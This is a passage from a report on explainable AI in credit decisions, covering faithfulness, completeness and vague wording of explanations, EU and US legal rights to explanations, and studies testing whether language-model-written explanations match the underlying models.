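Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They argue that an explanation only approximates the model, so it loses information by definition, and perfect faithfulness is a "unicorn". This seems right for large neural networks but too strong in general, because the bank's if-then rule loses no information. With a graded standard, it also matters where the errors fall, because an explanation that is right about 99 applicants in 100 may be wrong about the borderline applicant who complains.

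Not everyone thinks that an explanation has to be true. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, accept one that at least approximates the truth, but they require it to be relevant to the purpose of the question and to let the hearer act in a more informed way. They point out that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason for a refused loan and still explain nothing, much like "because I said so".

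In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) say that whether an explanation needs to be true depends on its use. When a service robot does something surprising, they think it may be better to give the user an explanation she is likely to understand or accept than the true one. Investigators and regulators, however, want the real reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg would be uneasy about the robot. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they say that explainers have an incentive to make explanations plausible, and they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. Their caution is appropriate for loan decisions, because the bank writes the letter and benefits if the applicant accepts it.

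### The whole truth

The loan sentence could be perfectly faithful and still leave out most of the policy. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish soundness from completeness. *Soundness* ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of an explanation truthfully describes the system. *Completeness* ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation describes all of the system. Soundness in this sense is what this report calls faithfulness.

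To find out how much of each people need, they built a program that recommended songs. It looked for listeners with similar taste to find suitable artists, and then let 100 decision trees vote on which songs by those artists to play. The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, got up to eight songs each, along with paper sheets that explained the choices. The researchers varied the sheets between four groups:

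- One group got sheets that were both highly faithful and highly complete. They described the vote of the 100 trees, gave an overview of the whole process, and showed all 15 similar listeners.
- Another got the same account of the vote, but no overview and only five listeners.
- A third got the overview and all 15 listeners, but a drastically simplified account of the song choice, with a single feature such as loudness in place of the 100 trees.
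- The last got something in between on both counts.

The researchers then scored each participant's understanding of the program by counting correct and incorrect statements. Three of the four best scores came from the group with the fullest sheets, and most people with the middle version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest sheets to overwhelm people and the middle version to work best. People with the faithful but incomplete sheets also scored badly. The group with the one-feature version had the second-best average score but trusted their sheets least, and one of them complained that the explanation kept going back to loudness.

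This is evidence against assuming that shorter is always better, but it isn't strong. Each group had only four or five people, and they spent up to two hours with the material, which few loan applicants would do. The sheets were also mostly diagrams, so the study doesn't show how completeness works in prose.

One of its observations applies more easily to the loan letter. Every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a full list of the features it could use. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) address the same problem, that readers infer things an explanation doesn't state. They propose pairing explanations so that one fills the gaps in another. An applicant who reads about income and debts may well assume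 that her steady job counts too. If the lender considers only income and debts, the letter could correct her by adding "We look at nothing else."

The loan sentence describes which applicants the bank accepts, but not what separates those it rejects from those it sends to a loan officer.

### The meaning of the words

A faithful and complete text can still mislead readers who understand its words differently. Alonso and Mencar therefore insist on cointension, which requires the curve for "high income" to match the implicit meaning that readers supply from their knowledge of the language.

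The loan example shows why this condition matters. Under the bank's curve, "high income" is half true at 3,000 euros, where the accept region begins. Suppose that for one reader it starts to be true at 3,000, is half true at 4,500, and is fully true at 6,000. If she earns 3,800 and has few debts, the bank would accept her, but she will read the sentence, conclude that it wouldn't, and perhaps never apply. Nobody sends an explanation to people who didn't apply, so the bank might not notice.

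Alonso and Mencar assume that a word's implicit meaning depends on context but is shared by everyone who speaks the same language. If readers disagree about the meaning, no single curve can match what all of them understand, and a bank can at best match what most of them do. Experiments on words such as "many" and "most" examine how much readers disagree. Numbers largely avoid the problem, though "at least 3,000 euros" could still mean before or after tax.

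### Why this rather than that?

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He complained that explainable AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, even though they were the people least able to judge what is useful to a layperson.

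His central finding is that explanations are *contrastive*. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected, called the *foil*. A shorter paper by Miller and two colleagues, *Explainable AI* (2017), points out that this often makes the explainer's job easier, since she has to know only the difference between the two cases and not every cause.

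In a three-way decision, each outcome has two alternatives, or foils, and the explanation can differ for each. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant who earns 1,800 euros a month and spends 20 per cent of it on repayments. It rejects her *rather than accepting her* because she earns less than 3,000, and *rather than sending her to the loan officer* because she earns no more than 2,000. With an extra 300 euros a month, she would be sent to the loan officer but not accepted. The loan sentence helps only with the contrast between acceptance and the other two outcomes, and even there she can't tell from it whether her income or her debts were the problem.

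In the NIST report, Phillips and colleagues cite research in which people could find it easier to understand why a system behaved a certain way than why it did not. So it may be better to state the contrast in positive terms ("we accept people from 3,000 euros, and you earn 1,800") than to describe at length why a loan wasn't granted.

Miller also found that people rarely expect all the causes of an event. They select one or two, under the influence of various biases, and are satisfied with those. Explanations are also social, in that the explainer adapts them to what she thinks the other person believes. Probabilities matter less than causes. "Eighty per cent of people like you default" is unsatisfying unless someone also explains why they default. This last finding gives some support to verbal explanations, but only to those that give causes, since a sentence like "Most people like you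 default" still only reports a statistic.

### Why the conditions conflict

The loan sentence has 11 words. A version that states the thresholds, "We accept people who earn at least 3,000 euros a month and spend at most 30 per cent of it on repayments", has 22. To cover the whole policy, the bank would have to add "reject those who earn 2,000 or less or spend 50 per cent or more, and refer everyone else to a loan officer", for a total of 44 words. That is still readable, but with more inputs the bank would soon have to choose between completeness and brevity.

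The way details are presented can soften this conflict. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations, which some participants saw all at once and others could open step by step. People who opened the details step by step took in significantly more while reporting about as much mental effort as those with the summaries. Those who saw the same details all at once did not consistently give better criticism than those with a summary. Participants preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable with them, but the researchers did not take this as evidence that the summaries were adequate. A bank could follow this pattern by putting the 11 words at the top of the letter and the 44 underneath.

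Vagueness causes a different conflict. One accepted applicant who earns 2,900 euros would refute the explanation "the bank accepts people who earn at least 3,000 euros". No single applicant refutes "the bank accepts people with a high income", because the bank can always reply that 2,900 is high. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires any proper check to be able to refute the explanation. Otherwise the explanation fits almost anything. The paper cites an earlier finding that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after the model's internal settings are randomised. The "high income" explanation has a similar defect, because a second bank with a threshold of 5,000 euros could give the same explanation.

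The vagueness that makes the sentence easy to read also makes it hard to criticize. If the bank published its curves for "high" and "low", one case would again be enough to refute the sentence. But an applicant who has to look up a curve to understand a word would be better off with the number.

### A boundary that resists short rules

Some decision regions are hard to describe, even to a patient reader, because the available words don't match the region's shape. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a boundary along the line *y* = *x*. Suppose a bank should lend to people whose savings, *x*, exceed their debts, *y*. On a graph, the accept region is everything below the diagonal.

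An ordinary decision tree can't draw a diagonal. It asks about one quantity at a time ("are the savings above 20,000?"), so each of its rules describes a rectangle with upright and level sides, and it has to build the diagonal as a staircase. With savings and debts between 0 and 100,000 euros, a tree with ten steps would contain ten rules like this one:

IF savings are between 10,000 and 20,000 AND debts are below 15,000, THEN accept.

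This misclassifies some applicants. One with savings of 12,000 and debts of 13,000 gets a loan, while one with savings of 18,000 and debts of 17,000 does not. If applicants are spread evenly over the square, a staircase with *n* equal steps misclassifies 1/(4*n*) of them, so ten steps misclassify 2.5 per cent. Halving the error doubles the length of the explanation, so an error of 1 per cent takes 25 rules and an error of 0.1 per cent takes 250.

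Sheh and Monteath consider these rules roughly as informative to a human as a neural network's weights, although decision trees are the standard example of a transparent model. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it.

The short sentence "we lend to people who have more than they owe" conveys the idea behind the staircase better than any list of rules. But it isn't strictly faithful to the tree, and it would mislead the people on the corners of the steps, which no short sentence captures. The evaluative expressions of the previous section don't help either, because "high savings and low debts" also judges one quantity at a time. Describing a diagonal requires comparisons between quantities, such as "more than". With two hundred inputs, there may be no everyday word for the combination that matters.

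### Logically sufficient reasons

João Marques-Silva, a computer scientist who works on automated reasoning, has argued for a much stricter kind of explanation. Take an applicant and the decision she received. A set of her characteristics is a *sufficient reason* if everyone who shares those characteristics gets the same decision, whatever else is true of them, and if no smaller part of the set would do. In symbols, if the applicant has the values *v*₁, ..., *v*ₙ and receives the decision *c*, then a set *S* of inputs is sufficient when

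for every possible case *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, then the model's decision on *x* is *c*.

For the applicant with 1,800 euros and repayments of 20 per cent, income alone is a sufficient reason for the rejection, because the bank rejects everyone who earns 1,800. For an accepted applicant with 3,500 euros and 26 per cent, a sufficient reason must include both numbers, because a bad enough value for either would have prevented acceptance.

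A sufficient reason is attractive because it guarantees the decision in every possible case where it holds. A feature attribution ranks the inputs by influence, but the ranking doesn't entail the decision, and Marques-Silva and his colleagues have constructed small models for which standard attribution scores rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. When a wrong explanation could lead to someone losing their liberty or their health, it is hard to see why anyone should accept a weaker explanation if a sufficient reason is available.

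A sufficient reason is often too long to read easily. Suppose a model checks 200 yes-or-no facts about an applicant and accepts her if at least 101 are favourable. Any sufficient reason for an acceptance must then list at least 101 facts, because if it listed only 100, the other 100 could all be unfavourable and she would be rejected. The full set of accepted applicants, however, has a very short description, "everyone who passes more than half of our 200 tests". One remedy is to accept a shorter reason that holds in, say, 95 per cent of cases, but this gives up the guarantee that made the approach attractive.

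Sufficient reasons can also be too selective. The applicant who earns 1,800 euros and lives in the excluded postcode would be rejected for either fact alone, so a letter that mentions only her income gives a logically sufficient reason without revealing the postcode rule. The reasons for *accepted* applicants would reveal the rule, because they must include living outside that postcode, but accepted applicants seldom ask for an explanation.

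### The European right to an explanation

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was in fact good.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Its Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide this information, or at least to explain properly why it couldn't. According to a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, the court that had to enforce the ruling was unsure what the company should do in practice,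 so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company in this position must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the purpose is to let people understand which of their personal data the company used. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court says the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision.

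Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this test, because the court regarded neither as concise and intelligible enough. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the duty as an explanation of procedure and principles instead of disclosure of the algorithm. The court suggested that one adequate method would be to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

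If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it can't simply refuse to give one. It has to inform the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Phillips and colleagues had already warned that someone who collects many explanations could piece together a company's proprietary model.

The judgment supports explanations in plain language, but it doesn't favour vague words over numbers. The bank's if-then rule would probably satisfy the court, as it is short and anyone can follow it. The loan sentence is less likely to, because it tells an applicant which of her data counted but not what the bank means by "high", which makes the decision hard to challenge. It is also difficult to tell people how different data would have changed the result without giving a number.

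### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a separate right. Under Article 86, someone subject to a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems covered include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

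The two rights cover different situations. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR applies to automated decisions, so it may not cover the applicant whose file goes to a loan officer. Article 86 can also apply when a person makes the final decision based on a system's output. But the Act doesn't count a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people have written. Article 86 therefore wouldn't cover the bank's two thresholds, though it would cover a model that had learned the same thresholds from past loans. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

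It has become unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the Omnibus probably did not change its date. But the Article covers only high-risk systems, and the European Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define them. Until a court decides otherwise, a bank could therefore argue that the right does not yet apply to any system.

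### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before machine learning was common in banking. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A lender may not just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. This rules out the kind of answer that Besold and Uckelman compare to "because I said so".

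Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender must give its actual reasons, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan, and a lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored. More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, according to the commentary. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough and "too short a period of residence" is optional. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, this identifies the attributes without explaining their use. One of the reasons on the regulation's sample form, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", is as vague as anything in the loan sentence.

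Lenders must give specific reasons whatever technology they use. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, stated that the complexity of lenders' algorithms doesn't excuse them from this duty. The bureau can withdraw guidance, as it did with dozens of documents in May 2025, but the duty is in the Act itself, so only Congress can remove it.

### Legal tests and research criteria

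| Condition | GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | procedure and principles actually applied | "meaningful" explanations | actual reasons |
| Completeness | which data the company used and how, but not every step | role of the system and main elements of the decision | principal reasons, usually no more than four |
| Cointension | intelligible, with no test on readers | "clear", with no test on readers | no test on readers |
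| "Why this rather than that?" | suggested, through the effect of different data | not mentioned | not required |
| Brevity | concise | main elements only | a short list |

The legal tests come closest to Miller's account of explanation, in which people select a few causes for a particular listener. All three concern a decision about one person, and none requires a lender to describe all the conditions under which it would accept an applicant. An applicant may therefore be able to find out that the lender used the wrong income for her, but not whether it treats people like her differently from others, because that requires comparing many decisions.

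A letter that mentions only the applicant's low income gives a logically sufficient reason, but the law can require more. Under the GDPR, she should be able to learn that the bank also used her postcode. In the United States, the bank would have to disclose that it used her postcode if this was one of the principal reasons for its decision.

None of these laws requires a lender to test its letters on readers, so a word like "high" can pass as clear because the lawyers on both sides find it clear. Faithfulness is even harder to enforce, because neither an applicant nor a judge can tell that a fluent, specific letter is false just by reading it. Someone has to compare the letter with the model. An authority that obtains the details of an algorithm in a trade secrets dispute could do this, but the customer normally can't.

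## Computer tests: does the text match the model?

A researcher with access to both a letter and the decision model behind it can compare the two, which a customer normally can't do, and a computer can repeat the comparison for thousands of letters. The likely errors depend on how the text was produced. A program can fill a template with the rule that led to the decision. Researchers can train a language model (a program that learns from examples to produce text) to turn tables of numbers into sentences. A company can also use a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o, either to put rules or feature attributions into words or to explain a decision that GPT-4o made itself.

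### Filling in a template

*ExMo* (Mainali, Psychoula and Petitcolas, 2022) describes a model that is an ordered list of if-then rules. The program goes down the list, and the first rule that fits the case supplies both the prediction and the explanation. One patient in their diabetes data has a blood glucose of 152 and a body mass index of 34.2. The first rule fits her, so the program reports that her probability of diabetes is 0.76 because her glucose is between 127.5 and 166.5 and her body mass index is above 29.65.

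Every number in that sentence comes straight from the rule, but the method works less well for rules further down the list. A second patient is 21, has a glucose of 108 and has been pregnant twice. The fifth rule is the first that fits her. The text attributes her probability of 0.3 to her glucose, age and number of pregnancies, but leaves out that the first four rules did not fit. The third rule gives a probability of 0.027 to anyone younger than 28.5 with a body mass index below 29.65. A slimmer woman with the same age, glucose and number of pregnancies would therefore meet every condition in the sentence but get 0.027 instead of 0.3, so the stated reasons are true but not logically sufficient.

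A literal template can also expose a bad rule. An older algorithm that Mainali and colleagues use for comparison gave the second patient a probability of 0.6 because her insulin was 0, which is below 16, and her body mass index was above 29.65. An insulin level of exactly zero probably means nobody measured it. A doctor could spot this in the template's sentence, but not in a smoother version worded as "low insulin and a high body mass index".

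A template that uses vague words needs a formula for choosing them, and the formula can be wrong. Simiński and Wnuk (2024), in *Automatic Extraction of Linguistic Description from Fuzzy Rule Base*, turn fuzzy rules into English with phrases like "loosely tiny". Their seven words for size run from "micro" through "medium" to "giant". For a fuzzy set with its centre at *m*, on a quantity with average *a* and standard deviation *s*, the published formula for the position in this list is

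2(*a* − *m*) / *s* + 3

If "micro" is number 0, then "medium" is number 3, which is right for a set centred on the average. But the formula seems to run backwards, since a centre above the average gives a lower position and so a word for something small. This may be a misprint, and the program may well assign the words correctly. The paper's first demonstration couldn't show whether it does, because it uses a symmetrical surface on which swapping "tiny" and "large" throughout produces the same four rules.

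Mistakes of this kind are at least systematic. Once someone has found one, a single correction repairs every text the template will ever produce.

### Training a model to write the sentences

Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei, in *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, wanted texts that read less stiffly. They used LIME, SHAP and two other methods to chart feature attributions for models on 40 datasets. Eight computer scientists then described the charts in prose. One wrote that a classifier had labelled a wine "high quality" with a likelihood of 94.37 per cent, mainly because of its acidity, sulphates and alcohol.

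Burton and colleagues collected 700 descriptions, of which 469 passed a manual check for accuracy and for answering the set questions. About a third failed, even though the writers were specialists and had the chart in front of them. The team used most of the descriptions that passed to train BART and T5, two fairly small language models. They replaced feature names with codes such as F4 so that the models would learn to read the numbers and not just memorise the tasks.

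The generated texts were fluent but often wrong. Burton and colleagues checked 30 texts from each of eight versions of BART and found that between 25 and 42 per cent of the sentences, depending on the version, contained an error or made no sense. The best version wrote about six sentences per text, of which an average of one and a half were faulty.

Sentences about the prediction itself or the most influential features were mostly right, but sentences about "all the remaining features" and similar groups were faulty between 49 and 91 per cent of the time. In one example, a model predicted that an employee would leave the company. The generated text named three features that supported the prediction and stated that all the others counted against it, although education and job level supported it too. Such errors matter because readers rely on these sentences to learn what else the model uses.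 The sentence that would help the loan applicant most, "We look at nothing else", is also a claim about all the remaining features.

Burton and colleagues also used three standard scores that compare a generated text with a human-written one, either by shared wording or by estimated similarity of meaning. Their baseline, a plain template that copied its contents directly from the attribution, came last on all three. Among the 16 trained versions of BART and T5, the one with the best average rank had faults in 38 per cent of its sentences, while the one with the fewest known faults came thirteenth. The scores measure resemblance to human writing, so they are closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

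When Burton and colleagues asked T5 direct questions about a table of attributions, it gave single values correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. It named the least important features correctly in 73 per cent of cases, and BART did so in only 39 per cent. So part of the difficulty is picking out the right group of features, regardless of writing style.

### Giving the numbers to a general model

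Larger language models can do this without special training. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a short list of features, each with its value and its SHAP value (how much it raised or lowered the prediction). For one house, the living space was 2,090 square feet and had a SHAP value of 16,382, and GPT-4o wrote that the space raises the predicted price by about $16,400.

They then gave each text to GPT-4o again, with different instructions, and had it grade accuracy, completeness and fluency, meaning how well the style matched a few hand-written samples. Without samples to imitate, the texts got nearly perfect marks for accuracy but were long and stiff. With three hand-written samples, the fluency score rose from about 2.5 to 3.7 out of 4, but the share of texts marked accurate fell to 78 per cent. Adding samples that the grader had already approved worked better.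 One table gives an average accuracy of 95 per cent for the best setting. However, the scores for the nine collections of texts, averaged over the two best settings, come to only about 80 per cent, so the higher figure may leave out some of the difficult ones.

One of the difficult collections concerned malware in PDF files, and the grader marked every text in it as inaccurate. Its hand-written samples contained phrases such as "the large total size (7 KB)", and GPT-4o copied this style. Zytek and colleagues suspect that the grader rejected words like "larger" because it lacked information about typical file sizes, and they count this as a weakness of the grader. But the model that wrote the texts lacked that information too. It received a file size and a SHAP value, and neither shows whether the file is large compared with others. If the grader did reject the texts for this reason, its marks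 were arguably fair.

Putting any feature attribution into vague words raises the same problem. "Your income is low" compares an applicant with other people or with a standard, but an attribution for one decision contains no such comparison. Someone has to supply it, as the bank did when it drew a curve for "high income". Otherwise the language model will supply one from its training data.

It is also unclear how far the grader can be trusted. On 50 texts, some with known faults and some with none, its marks for accuracy agreed with human ones in 96 per cent of cases, and it marked one of the 16 inaccurate texts as accurate. But Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its instructions on those same 50 texts until it agreed often enough, so this was not an independent test. On new material it sometimes failed, for example by rejecting a correct sentence about a poisonous mushroom. A language model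 used as a judge may also favour fluent text, especially its own. The 50 texts varied in their numbers and in the direction of the influences, so the test couldn't show whether good style hid errors from the grader.

It is safer to have the language model only read the text and let ordinary code judge it. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a model extracts what each text claims about the features, such as their order of importance and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. A program then compares these claims with the SHAP table. The researchers tested the method on 60 texts generated from shuffled SHAP values, and the check caught all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 other texts, seven of which seem to have been faulty. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a loop in which a second program sends the errors back to the writing model with instructions to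 correct them. Style has much less influence on this kind of verdict. But the comparison covers only claims with an entry in the table, so it would not catch an unfounded description such as "large".

Some errors may be more likely for some people than for others. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) proposes to measure this, partly because earlier work suggests that language models reverse the direction of counterintuitive influences. Suppose a bank's model counts a long period in the same job against an applicant. The language model might list her long employment as a strength in the letter. The paper also tracks mentions of protected attributes such as sex. The decision model never received these, so if a text cites one as a reason, the language model has made it up, and the applicant could be told of discrimination that never took place.

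General models can put rules into words, as well as attributions. In *Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems*, Perez-Ferreiro, Catala and colleagues (2025) did this for heart disease, using a fuzzy system for the approximate reasoning and a language model for the writing. The set-ups they tested differed significantly in hallucinations (content that the model invents), with a p-value below 0.001, and the texts were significantly shorter without a loss of accuracy. They conclude only that this "hints at good faithfulness". The caution is appropriate, because a p-value shows that a difference is unlikely to be chance, not how large it is. A drop from 50 invented claims to 40 could be highly significant even if the text remained useless to a cardiologist.

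This design is the closest of all these to what a bank would need to explain its policy in vague words. The fuzzy rules give "high income" a definite meaning, so an automatic check could at least show whether the language model applied the term in the same cases as the rules.

### When the attribution is wrong

A comparison between a text and a SHAP table can't detect an error in the table. In Marques-Silva's small models, some standard attribution scores rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one, and an accurate summary of those scores will repeat the mistake. Mainali and colleagues also cite research in which methods such as SHAP could be manipulated to hide a model's bias. A bank might do this to conceal its postcode rule, and every letter about income and debts would then pass the check.

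The alternative is to test the text against the model itself. *FLEX* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2019) presents a system that finds the features responsible for an image-classifying neural network's decision and links them to words. The paper also introduces a decision-relevance metric, which measures how faithful the text is to the model's reasoning, and reports better results than earlier systems on two standard datasets.

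In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) went further and interfered with the model. Their system picks the ten neurons (units in the network) that contributed most to a decision and uses another program to describe what each one detects. GPT-4 turns the result into a paragraph. According to a typical paragraph, the model classified a picture as "lakeside" because it detected water in the lower half and mountains in the upper half.

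If the text is right, hiding the water and the mountains should change the decision. Annotators covered the parts of each picture that the text mentioned, up to half of its area, and the decision changed for 88 per cent of the pictures. With texts from a captioning program that had no access to the classifier's reasoning, the decision still changed for 50 per cent, presumably because covering much of a picture often changes the decision whichever parts are hidden. The difference of 38 points is therefore more informative than the 88 per cent alone.

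In the reverse test, annotators covered everything except the parts the text mentioned. The decision still changed for 66 per cent of the pictures, so those parts were usually not enough to produce the decision. The two competing systems did worse, at 80 and 84 per cent. In a third test, annotators read the text and chose, from a list of neuron descriptions, up to five neurons to switch off. Switching them off changed the decision in 66 per cent of cases, against about 20 per cent with the competing texts.

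Separate ratings of GPT-4's part in the process showed invented content in 8 per cent of the texts and omissions in 44 per cent. Annotators judged only 58 per cent of the texts correct overall. Wojciechowski and colleagues had told GPT-4 to summarise and to put readability first, so they regard the omissions as expected. They also warn that the tools that select and describe the neurons sometimes make mistakes, which can introduce errors before GPT-4 writes the text.

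So the same texts look good or mediocre depending on the test. Sun (2026) argues in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single measure is enough for all tasks. For a lender, the reverse test is probably the most instructive, because it shows whether the stated reasons alone would have led to the decision.

### Asking the model to explain itself

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that when a language model is asked to explain its decision, the answer is "simply another execution of the language model". The model generates the answer word by word to suit the request, and nothing ties it to the computation that produced the decision. The answer could still be correct, much as a person can know her own habits without any access to her neurons, but someone has to check it.

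Counterfactual explanations are easy to check. If a model's explanation is that it would have accepted an applicant with an income of 3,000 euros a month, one can give it the same application with that income and see whether it accepts. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested several families of language models this way. The models sometimes struggled to produce a counterfactual, and when they did produce one, their later predictions often disagreed with it.

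Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, worked out how far off the answers were. They gave seven language models three simple tasks:

- predict from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000
- predict from size and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether a house costs more than $1.5 million
- predict from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol whether someone has heart disease

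Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases. The researchers asked each model to decide every case, so they knew its decision regions completely. They then asked the model how a case would have to differ to get the opposite decision.

A good answer has to be *valid*, meaning that the decision really changes when the model sees the altered case afresh. It should also be *minimal*, meaning that no smaller change would have worked. To measure the size of a change, Mayne and colleagues took the difference on each feature as a fraction of its range and averaged over the features. Adding two bedrooms, where the data run from one to five, covers half the range of one feature out of four, which gives a distance of 0.125. The *excess distance* of a valid answer is then

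distance to the suggested case − distance to the nearest case with the other decision

When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the decision, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was often far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid answer every time, but when asked what would make a house expensive, 46 per cent of its answers described the most extreme house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer is about as uninformative as telling a loan applicant that they would have got the loan if they were a millionaire.

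When they asked for the *smallest* change, the models overcorrected. On the income task, the average share of valid answers fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The models typically suggested a change so small that their own decision stayed the same. These are the results for o3:

| Task | Excess distance, any change | Excess distance, smallest change | Exactly minimal, any change | Exactly minimal, smallest change |
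|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 17.5% |

The small excess distances under "smallest change" are misleading on their own because they cover only valid answers, and about 60 per cent of o3's answers in that setting were invalid. Across all seven models, the answer was exactly minimal in 2.9 per cent of cases when the researchers asked for any change and in 14.9 per cent when they asked for the smallest.

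Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. The models did seem to have stable decision regions to describe, because when the researchers put the income task to Llama 3.3 in 50 wordings, 91 per cent of its invalid answers stayed invalid under every one. Arithmetic wasn't the whole problem either, since o3 picked the nearest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials. The most telling evidence is a DeepSeek model's written reasoning. In the 30 samples the researchers read, it treated the decision as belonging to some outside model that it couldn't consult, and never tried to predict its own decision. Explicit instructions to do so raised the share of valid answers only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

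These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the more capable models in the study had no clear advantage. The tasks also had at most four inputs, while a real credit application has many more.

The finding matters for the law because the Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A lender that asked its language model for the smallest change that would get an application approved could tell an applicant to earn 100 euros more, then refuse her again once she did. It would do better to rerun the model on altered applications, find the approved one closest to the original and put the result into a template.

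### Describing a group of decisions

Most of these texts explain one decision at a time. Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) built *MaNtLE* to describe how a model treats a whole group of cases, which is closer to describing a decision region. The system takes about ten cases and the model's decisions on them, then writes an if-then sentence that fits them.

Nobody has thousands of real models with known verbal explanations, so Menon and colleagues generated about 200,000 artificial tasks. A program first wrote a rule with meaningless names, such as "If pdsu lesser than or equal to 1014, then no", and a set of cases to go with it. Some rules contained "and", "or" or "not", and others had words such as "seldom" or "certainly". A version of T5 then learned to infer the rule from the cases.

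On artificial tasks it hadn't seen before, the system often left out part of a rule. In one example, the true rule had two conditions joined by "and", but the generated sentence mentioned only one and added "definitely". In the bank example, this kind of error would produce "if income is at least 3,000, then definitely accept", with no mention of debts.

Menon and colleagues tested the sentences on real data with a simulated user, a program that translates each sentence into an executable rule and applies it. A sentence's *faithfulness* is how closely its rule reproduces the model's decisions on the ten cases the sentence came from. *Simulatability* is the same measure on new cases. They used data on income, reoffending and travel insurance, with four types of model for each. They compared the system with LIME and with Anchors, a method that finds rules that hold with high probability for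 cases similar to a given one.

The headline result is that MaNtLE's explanations were on average 37 per cent more faithful than LIME's and 11 per cent more faithful than those from Anchors. These are relative gains. The averages below, calculated from the published results for all 12 combinations of data and model, give the percentage of decisions that each method reproduced:

| Method | Same ten cases | New cases |
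|---|---|---|
| LIME | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Anchors | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| MaNtLE, first sentence it produces | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| MaNtLE, best of several sentences | 72.2 | 55.4 |

The system did better than Anchors only on the ten cases it had already seen, and only in the version that writes several sentences and keeps the one that best fits those cases. Choosing a sentence by the same measure later used to score it is bound to raise its score. New cases are a better test of whether a sentence describes the model, and on those Anchors was ahead on average and in 8 of the 12 combinations.

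The competition also limited each method to 15 queries of the model, whereas LIME normally uses about 5,000 variations of a case. Menon and colleagues justify the limit by the cost of querying large commercial models. That is reasonable for an outsider investigating someone else's system, but a bank that explains its own model can query it as often as it likes.

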